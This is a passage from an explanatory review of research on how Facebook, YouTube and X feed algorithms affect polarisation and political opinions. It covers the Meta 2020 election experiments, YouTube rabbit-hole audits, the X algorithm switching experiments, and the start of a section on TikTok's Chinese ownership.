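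Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Neil Malhotra, one of the paper's lead researchers, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the findings apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. He is right to set that limit, but in doing so he concedes much of the criticism. If the emergency changes calmed the algorithmic feed, the experiment was less likely to detect any harm that the ordinary feed does.

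This criticism applies less to the other experiments. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, both groups had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency changes applied to both, and Meta restored the deactivated accounts the day after the election. Still, according to a later paper from the project, which Iyer summarises, views of widely shared misinformation had already fallen almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote.

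The episode is also relevant to ownership because Meta could quickly change how much unreliable news reached its users, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Some employees have said that Meta later reversed the safeguards to protect its growth. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed temporarily when it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did so in 2020, when it also had an obvious reason to worry about unrest.

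### Meta's part in the research

Meta paid for the research and handled the data on individual users, and some of its employees were authors. The academics took no payment from the company for the work, though nine of the academics on the deactivation paper had other financial ties to it, such as past grants, consulting fees or shares. The agreement gave the academics the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block a result. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* explains that Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

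The researchers also registered their plans before they had the data, which makes it hard to hide an unwelcome finding. Registration does not prevent the platform from changing its algorithm during the study, however. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". His criticism is about which questions the project asked, and is no reason to think that the answers are false.

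Some public reactions went further than the results supported. Meta presented the results as evidence in its favour, while *Science* put the words "Wired to Split" on its cover. Messing objects to both. Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, also argue that some people wrongly read the papers as clearing social media of responsibility for divisive content.

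### Short experiments and a shared supply of posts

Participants had used Facebook for years before the experiments began. If it had already polarised them, a few weeks or months might not undo the effect. Gentzkow accepts in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that the platforms may have contributed to polarisation in the past. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and longer-standing users, which partly answers this objection, but nobody in their study was new to social media.

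Most of the interventions also tested changes in only one direction. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not test the effect of increasing it. Increasing it could have a larger effect than reducing it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports later research on X, which found that the effects of switching the algorithm on persist after users go back to a chronological feed.

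In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, tries to quantify these limits. He estimates the experimental effects of changing the feed at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 in national affective polarisation over 40 years. He thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they changed one person's feed for a short time and left their friends' and family's feeds unchanged. He concludes that the results are compatible with social media having caused the entire rise, but his multipliers, which he describes as rough, imply at most 0.3 to 0.6, or about a quarter to a half of it.

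Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Several other countries with just as much social media have not become similarly polarised. This evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it covers decades and whole populations, which the experiments do not.

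The effect that feeds may have on what people post is the hardest to test. Only about one in 20,000 American Facebook users had like-minded sources pushed down their feed, too few to give publishers or politicians a reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm can influence attitudes indirectly by rewarding certain kinds of post. Even people with a chronological feed were reading posts by friends and publishers who were used to the algorithm's rewards. To measure that influence, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities, for long enough that people started posting differently.

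## YouTube: whether recommendations change opinions

In a 2018 opinion piece for the New York Times, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that its recommendations kept getting more extreme, with videos of Donald Trump's rallies leading to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons.

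In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "rabbit hole" for filter-bubble recommendations that also become more extreme as the viewer continues. For YouTube to radicalise anyone, the videos must then change what that person believes.

### Why an early audit seemed to confirm the claim

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) sorted right-wing and contrarian channels by how extreme they were. The mildest group was the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" were right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often entertain white supremacist ideas. The "alt-right" channels promoted goals such as a white ethnostate.

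Ribeiro and colleagues traced users through more than 72 million comments. Many who at first commented only on milder channels later commented on alt-right ones, and this shift was much stronger than among the audiences of ordinary media channels. The shift looked like a pipeline, but it could have occurred even if most of the milder channels' viewers stayed where they were. Suppose 100,000 people comment on milder channels, and 1,000 of them later comment on extreme channels that have 2,000 commenters in all. Half of the extreme channels' commenters would have come from milder ones, even though 99% of the milder channels' commenters never moved. Comments also don't show how anyone found a video.

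The team also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Viewers could easily reach alt-lite videos from the Intellectual Dark Web, but could reach alt-right videos only through YouTube's suggestions of other channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, categorised nearly 800 political channels and concluded instead that the algorithm steered viewers away from radical material. Both teams studied the recommendations available to an anonymous viewer rather than personalised ones, and their data don't show how many people follow them.

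YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this had cut the time people spent on "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Researchers can't recreate the older system, so they can't run experiments on the version Tufekci described.

### What real viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used browsing records from before the change, covering more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Most of the news they watched on YouTube came from mainstream sources. On average, people didn't watch more radical videos as a session went on or as the months passed, and they often reached them through links on other websites. People who watched far-right videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere, which suggested that they brought their tastes to YouTube.

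That last inference is weaker than it seems, because Google also collects data about what people do on other sites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had 100 fake users visit news articles and then open YouTube. The recommendations became more similar to known false claims, by 0.013 on a scale with a maximum of 1, in a browser that allowed tracking but not in one that blocked it. The result is preliminary and the effect is tiny. But if YouTube does respond to browsing elsewhere, its recommendations could partly explain a match between what someone reads and what they watch.

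Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), a later study, recorded what people watched in 2020 and found very few recommendations of extremist channels and only a handful of rabbit holes. Viewers of these channels tended to subscribe to them, which the researchers took as a sign that people were seeking the videos out. But subscriptions don't show how someone first found a channel, and a recommendation may have played a part.

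### Bots that imitate a viewer and then stop

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users to separate viewers' choices from the algorithm's. The researchers deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each history, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

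One bot then carried on with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others ignored that person's choices and relied on recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page. The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, with higher scores further to the right, and calculated

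viewer's preference = average score of the real person's videos − average score of the recommended videos

For example, if the person's videos averaged 0.20 and the bot's averaged 0.08, the preference would be 0.12. A positive number means the person watched more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

The experiment found a positive gap for all three kinds of recommendation. The gap was small for people who watched centrist videos and large for heavy far-right viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 such videos would add roughly one standard deviation of the partisan scores (0.08). The gap did not change as the bots followed more recommendations, which is evidence against a rabbit hole effect. A similar test on far-left viewing histories gave similar results.

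Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots watch videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switch to a centrist's. Far-right videos vanished from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. The home page took longer to adjust for bots with a longer far-right history.

These results support the claim that YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the videos its most partisan viewers watched. They don't show what those people would have watched without recommendations, because their real viewing histories include videos they found through recommendations. Suppose a sidebar lists nine moderate videos and one far-right video, and a viewer always clicks the far-right one. A bot that picks at random would choose it one time in ten, so the method attributes the difference to the viewer's preference. Yet she might never have found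 those videos without the sidebar.

### Four experiments on an imitation of YouTube

Studies that use bots can't measure changes in opinion, so Liu and colleagues recruited people and built a video site that looked like YouTube. They downloaded real videos and YouTube's recommendations for them, then changed the mix of recommendations.

| Experiment | Issue | Began | People recruited | Who chose the videos |
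|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 | Participants |
| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 | Participants |
| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 | Participants |
| 4 | Minimum wage | May 2024 | 1,032 | Researchers |

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. They had to watch at least 30 seconds before skipping ahead. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants took another survey immediately afterward.

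Each person was randomly assigned balanced or slanted recommendations. The balanced set had two videos from each side, while the slanted set had three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't.

This slant is weaker than it sounds, because the recommendations followed the viewer's latest choice. Someone who started with a liberal video and then picked a conservative one got mostly conservative options next. A person choosing at random would pick a video from the starting video's side 75% of the time at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, 12 points more than with balanced recommendations.

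The slant did change what people watched, raising the share of like-minded videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations led moderates who started with a liberal video to watch for 7.3 minutes longer. In the gun-control experiment, they led moderates who started with a conservative video to watch for 4.9 minutes less.

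Slanted recommendations barely changed opinions. Liu and colleagues scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most groups showed no detectable effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where conservatives became 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. For comparison, a shift of 0.04 on the gun-control scale is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every question. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with a different pool of participants. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media.

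The fourth experiment directly tested the "rabbit hole" hypothesis. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up slightly more conservative than those who watched liberal ones, whether or not the videos became more extreme.

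### What a single session can show

Short videos can change opinions. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found that participants typically saw the persuasive material for under two minutes. Many of those experiments found strong effects, so 23 minutes of biased recommendations is a reasonable test of whether they change minds quickly.

But the slant only slightly changed what each person watched. Over four choices, an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points is between a quarter and half of one video. A change that small might have little effect on opinions even if partisan videos are persuasive.

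The first video that moderates saw made a larger difference. When the recommendations were slanted, it also influenced which videos they chose later. By a rough calculation, those who started with a liberal video and those who started with a conservative one differed by about two videos out of five, and their opinions then differed slightly. When the recommendations were balanced, the groups differed by little more than the first video, and Liu and colleagues could not detect a difference in opinion. This suggests that the amount of material from each side matters, though the experiments weren't designed to measure how much it matters.

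A single session also can't show whether small effects build up over months or fade between visits. Liu and colleagues describe a longer experiment by another team on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges made the users' news viewing more balanced but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. This is evidence that balancing people's viewing doesn't change their attitudes much, but the experiment didn't test whether a more one-sided feed would.

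The averages could hide large changes in a few people's opinions. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in 100 by half the length of the opinion scale, and nobody else, the average would shift by 0.005. The experiments could reliably detect only shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, so 1% of them is more than 2.5 million people.

Liu and colleagues also avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. Those subjects were central to the original fears, and people may have less settled views on them than on gun control. They also did not personalise the recommendations. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the claim that YouTube rapidly radicalises most of its viewers, but they provide much less evidence about its effect on a vulnerable minority.

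### Whether YouTube favours one party

Audits disagree about which way YouTube leans. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) created six kinds of fake user, from far left to far right, and concluded that YouTube's recommendation algorithm leans left in the United States. Chouaki and colleagues reported this lean even in accounts with no viewing history.

In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues found signs of the opposite bias, toward the right. The most right-wing of their 100,000 fake accounts received more recommendations from their own side than any other group did. Moderate accounts also got more right-leaning videos than left-leaning or moderate ones. Unlike real viewers, the accounts always followed the next recommendation.

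*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that YouTube pushes users of every ideology towards moderately conservative videos. In an earlier version of this research, participants logged in to their own accounts and followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one. The 2026 paper describes users as in mild echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour. The range of political views narrowed the longer users followed the recommendations, but the views did not become steadily more extreme.

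The political leaning of recommendations can also vary with a viewer's other interests. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 160 bots that mixed political videos with videos on subjects more popular among men or among women, and found that the two groups got different ideological mixes of recommendations. The study did not compare Democratic and Republican viewers, so it doesn't show which party YouTube favours.

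Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers score videos. An interview with a centrist senator could fall slightly left of zero on one scale and slightly right of it on another, so the average lean depends on where the scale's centre is. Comparing how closely recommendations to left-wing and right-wing accounts match each account's side reduces this problem. Haroon and colleagues made this comparison, but their result conflicts with the other 2023 audit, and neither audit is recent. YouTube may have a partisan skew, but the evidence doesn't establish its direction.

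*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) found that YouTube's French news recommendations over-represented both the far left and the far right relative to the centre during the 2022 presidential campaign.

### How far the findings apply to TikTok

YouTube is the closest American equivalent to TikTok. Both show large numbers of videos by strangers, and a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations drove about 70% of viewing. But people watching long YouTube videos choose among thumbnails or search for what they want, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues describe the user's control over TikTok's For You feed as "sharply constrained". Evidence that users' preferences dominate on YouTube may therefore not apply to TikTok.

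YouTube Shorts is more like TikTok than long-form YouTube is, but audits of Shorts have not measured which party it favours. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) found in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* that recommendations moved towards engaging, less varied videos sooner for Shorts than for long videos. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), recommendations that started from videos about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea quickly turned to entertainment. A feed like that would reinforce political views less because it would show less politics.

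Jiang, Arya and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *Long Story Short*. Starting from long and short versions of the same content from news organisations, they collected 50,000 pairs of recommendations. They report fundamental differences between the two algorithms. One of their measures was whether recommended videos shared the starting video's politics, which tests for reinforcement, not whether YouTube favours a party.

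The fourth experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most relevant to TikTok, because participants couldn't choose what came next. The experiment suggests that a feed's political balance could matter more than whether its videos become more extreme. In the 2024 TikTok audit, Republican and Democratic accounts differed by about 11.5 percentage points in the share of co-partisan content they received. Slanted recommendations on the imitation YouTube changed what conservatives watched by a similar amount, 12 points. One session on the imitation site had little or no effect on their opinions, but the TikTok skew lasted for months of a presidential campaign.

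## X: experiments with its feed algorithm

Researchers can run experiments on X's real feed without the company's help, because any user can switch between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid about 5,000 Americans to use one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on current issues to the right. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had mostly found no such change.

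Other teams have asked users about individual posts, moved hostile posts up and down the feed, and compared what X promotes with what its users value. Some of the results seem to contradict each other, partly because the teams measured different outcomes.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

The experiment ran from July to September 2023, when Musk had owned the platform for less than a year and had not yet endorsed Donald Trump. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. This created two experiments, one in which some of the 1,206 chronological users switched the algorithm on and one in which some of the 3,759 algorithmic users switched it off. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the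 time.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

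Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. Opposition to the Trump investigations rose by 5.5 points, and negative sentiment about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. Priority scores were multiples of one third, which suggests that the measure counted how many of a person's top three priorities were Republican ones. If so, the 4.7-point rise is equivalent to one person in seven replacing one priority with a Republican one.

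Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events and found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The true effect could be anywhere from a third of that estimate to nearly twice it.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The combined measure moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other half, so a small sample can't explain the result. A rough calculation from the published figures rules out a shift back towards liberal views of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

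Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of affective polarisation and party loyalty. Most of the change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm moved the parties' supporters slightly further apart on issues without making them dislike each other more.

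### What the algorithm changed in the feed

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. The two feeds had different mixes of posts, and those in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the other.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
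| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news outlets fell the most, appearing 58% less often in the algorithmic feed after adjusting for differences between users. The algorithm cut posts from liberal and conservative outlets by similar proportions, but liberal outlets had supplied more of the posts, so users lost more liberal news. Conservative posts became about 20% more common, and liberal posts about 3% more common.

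Even in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts were nearly twice as common as conservative ones, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the study by more than two to one. The algorithm showed users about three more conservative posts in every hundred than they would otherwise have seen. That seems a small change to shift anyone's opinions in seven weeks, but the algorithm also changed which accounts people followed.

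### Why switching it off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects were lopsided because switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow the accounts it had introduced them to. If the algorithm introduces a user to a conservative activist and she follows him, she will still see his posts in the chronological feed, which shows everyone she follows. People who had used the algorithmic feed for years already followed such accounts, so they kept seeing posts from them after the switch. This could also explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where researchers tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off.

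The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Chronological users who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not follow more liberal ones. As a result, their chronological feeds at the end contained nine more posts per hundred from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. That is about three times the difference the algorithm made directly. This estimate comes from a small group, because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end and most people had started on the algorithmic feed.

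The algorithm also showed people more posts by liberal activists, whose share of posts rose from 12.9% to 16.1%, while conservative activists' share rose from 8.4% to 11.0%. But only the conservative activists gained followers, so exposure alone can't explain the gain. They may have been more persuasive, or more novel to people who had seen few of them before, but the experiment tested neither idea.

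No participant in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the claim that its effects last depends on comparing two different groups of people.

### Whether the two groups were alike

Users have to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for serious news. They might therefore have responded differently to the algorithm for reasons other than how long they had used it. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They also used each person's background to estimate how likely they were to be a chronological user, and found that the effects did not vary significantly with that likelihood.

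These checks cover only what the survey measured. Someone who looks for a setting to avoid recommendations may care more about control than a person of the same age and education who never changes it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences. The differences don't undermine the result for chronological users, because those users were randomly assigned to switch the algorithm on or leave it off. But the other three-quarters of users might never have responded to the algorithm as chronological users did. In that case, switching it off would have no effect on them, even if the accounts they followed played no part.

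The group averages fit the explanation based on following. Within seven weeks, people who switched the algorithm on had come to resemble its long-standing users, with 40.9% of the switchers and 41.0% of the long-standing users expressing anti-Zelensky sentiment. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts people's views by a certain amount and they then stay there. But the long-standing users had chosen their feed or accepted the default, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. A better test would assign new users to a feed at random, wait several months and then switch half of them.

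The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X promotes highly engaging political content, which in this case happened to be more conservative. The popularity of the promoted posts and an earlier study that found a right-wing lean before Musk bought the company both support this explanation. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether engagement accounts for the whole difference.

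More recent tests also found a conservative lean. The 2026 audit by Morosini and colleagues used accounts run by AI agents. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning accounts about 22% more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did. It showed right-leaning accounts about 25% more right-leaning content and 17% less left-leaning content.

### Political posts that users don't want

Milli and colleagues studied how people reacted to individual posts. In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' algorithmic feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet.

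The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Immediately after reading the selected tweets, people felt worse about the other party (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, which suggests that the algorithm favoured tweets that provoked almost any kind of reaction.

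Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. For political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, so engagement was a poor measure of which political tweets people wanted to see.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on those answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side.

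Suppose a Democrat sees one tweet mocking Democrats and another mocking Republicans, and says she wants more only of the second. Ranking by her answers would halve the hostility in her feed, but all the remaining hostility would target Republicans. In the simulation, people's feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between this ranking and engagement ranking.

A small adjustment might avoid this problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the original simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues broke them in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not contain more tweets from the user's own side. However, they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. X has far more posts to choose from, which might include more civil ones from the other side.

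### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions that might have faded within minutes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested for a longer effect during the 2024 election campaign. The study's browser extension used a language model to check political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts normally made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

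The researchers ran two experiments side by side. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that the treated group saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted posts from other participants' feeds, and the treated group saw 23% more hostile posts. The table shows the effects compared with an unaltered feed, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
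|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are small and uncertain. The confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is more convincing. Democrats and Republicans responded in much the same way. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

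Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts on X affect people's feelings. Because they compared X's feed only with altered versions of it, they could not tell whether X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Altering the feed had no measurable effect on time spent on X or on how often people liked and reposted. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder political ones, so X might be able to show fewer of them without losing much activity.

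A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), supports that possibility. For six months around the same election, it randomly assigned 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit to unaltered feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable outlets with a range of political views. Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees and reduced a broader measure of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook, but 19 seconds more on X.

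The feed with added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction Stray and colleagues report for any single alternative. This is relevant to X because its algorithm cuts posts from news outlets by more than half. But people with that feed also reported worse experiences on the platforms, so an owner might hesitate to adopt it. The polarisation results combine all three platforms, so they don't show the effect of changing X alone. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, which left people's phone feeds unchanged and probably made the effects smaller.

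### The August 2026 reports about enraging posts

In August 2026, news reports said that X was feeding people, especially Democrats, posts that enraged them. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, wrote that the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the paper behind the reports, measured whether the posts X promotes express the values its users say they hold, but it did not measure anger.

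In September and October 2024, researchers asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model labelled the values in posts from the accounts those users followed. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post more or less likely to appear in the algorithmic feed. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the algorithm's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that they were reversed.

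The values expressed in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 for both Democrats and Republicans. The values that X promoted among those posts did not match users' values well, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
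| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study by the same team found a similar gap, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The researchers suggest that the cause is the feedback loop in which X learns from Democrats' replies to posts they object to. But the evidence about replies is limited, because they made up only 6.8% of engagement. The researchers had value labels for just 961 likes, reposts and replies, which implies about 65 replies.

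A simpler explanation is that Republicans may care more about tradition and security, which the algorithm favoured. It also favoured posts about following rules, and showed fewer about caring for others or protecting nature. The estimates of what X promotes appear to be the same for every user, so Republicans could match the algorithm better even if it had learned nothing about what annoys each Democrat. The gap would then be another sign of the conservative lean that Gauthier and colleagues found.

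Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, told Gault he would need to do more research to explain the gap. He said X might have more right-wing content, or Democrats might engage more with posts they disagree with. The audit by Morosini and colleagues provides some separate evidence that the parties' feeds differ. X's algorithm increased political content about twice as much for the audit's left-leaning accounts as for its right-leaning ones. It also increased polarising content more for the left-leaning accounts.

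X may have changed since then. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the company had cut recommendations of enraging posts by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the technology site Engadget. The report gives no data to support his claim.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

The findings on anger are compatible. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selects angrier posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts make people angrier while they scroll, though the feeling doesn't seem to last.

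The experiments don't conflict over issue attitudes either, because only Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the feed changed them, so their result has not been replicated. The other experiments targeted hostility or tried to bridge the parties, so there was little reason to expect them to move opinions to the left or right.

The results on affective polarisation are harder to reconcile. Gauthier and colleagues detected no increase from switching on X's algorithm, though an increase would be expected if the algorithm selects more hostile posts and those posts make people colder towards the other party.

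The effect may have been too small for them to detect. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that they could not rule out an increase of about 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the reduction that Stray and colleagues achieved. Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings by two degrees by removing about ten hostile posts in every hundred. Switching on X's algorithm added only about four political posts in every hundred, and some of those were probably mild. If the effect is proportional to the number of hostile posts, the algorithm would change feelings by less than one degree.

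The other half of Piccardi and colleagues' study counts against this explanation, because two or three extra hostile posts in every hundred apparently cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees. An effect that strong would probably have shown up when people switched the algorithm on. But the confidence interval extends down to 0.17 degrees, so the true effect may be much smaller.

Timing might also matter. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a week of altered feeds, in an election summer. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people in 2023 after seven weeks, when they may have got used to the new feed. However, the effect in the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues was still detectable after the election, which is some evidence against people getting used to a new feed.

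Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, but did not report how hostile the posts were. Without a measure of how many more hostile posts people see when they switch the algorithm on, it is unclear how large an effect on polarisation their experiment should have found.

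## Chinese ownership and what TikTok showed about China

The US government objected to ByteDance's ownership of TikTok because China could demand the data the app collected on more than 170 million Americans and could secretly manipulate what they saw. The government had no direct evidence that China had manipulated the feed in the United States, and the courts upheld the forced sale without requiring any. Researchers have looked for signs of manipulation by comparing how much criticism of China appears on TikTok and on its American rivals. They found much less on TikTok, but the reasons remain unclear.

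### Why Chinese ownership worried the government

A 2015 law requires Chinese companies to support China's national security authorities, and a 2017 law requires them to give the state full access to their data. American officials also pointed to a Communist Party committee inside ByteDance. According to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling on the sale, the company's chief editor headed the committee in 2022. Its members included at least 138 employees in Beijing, some of them senior managers.

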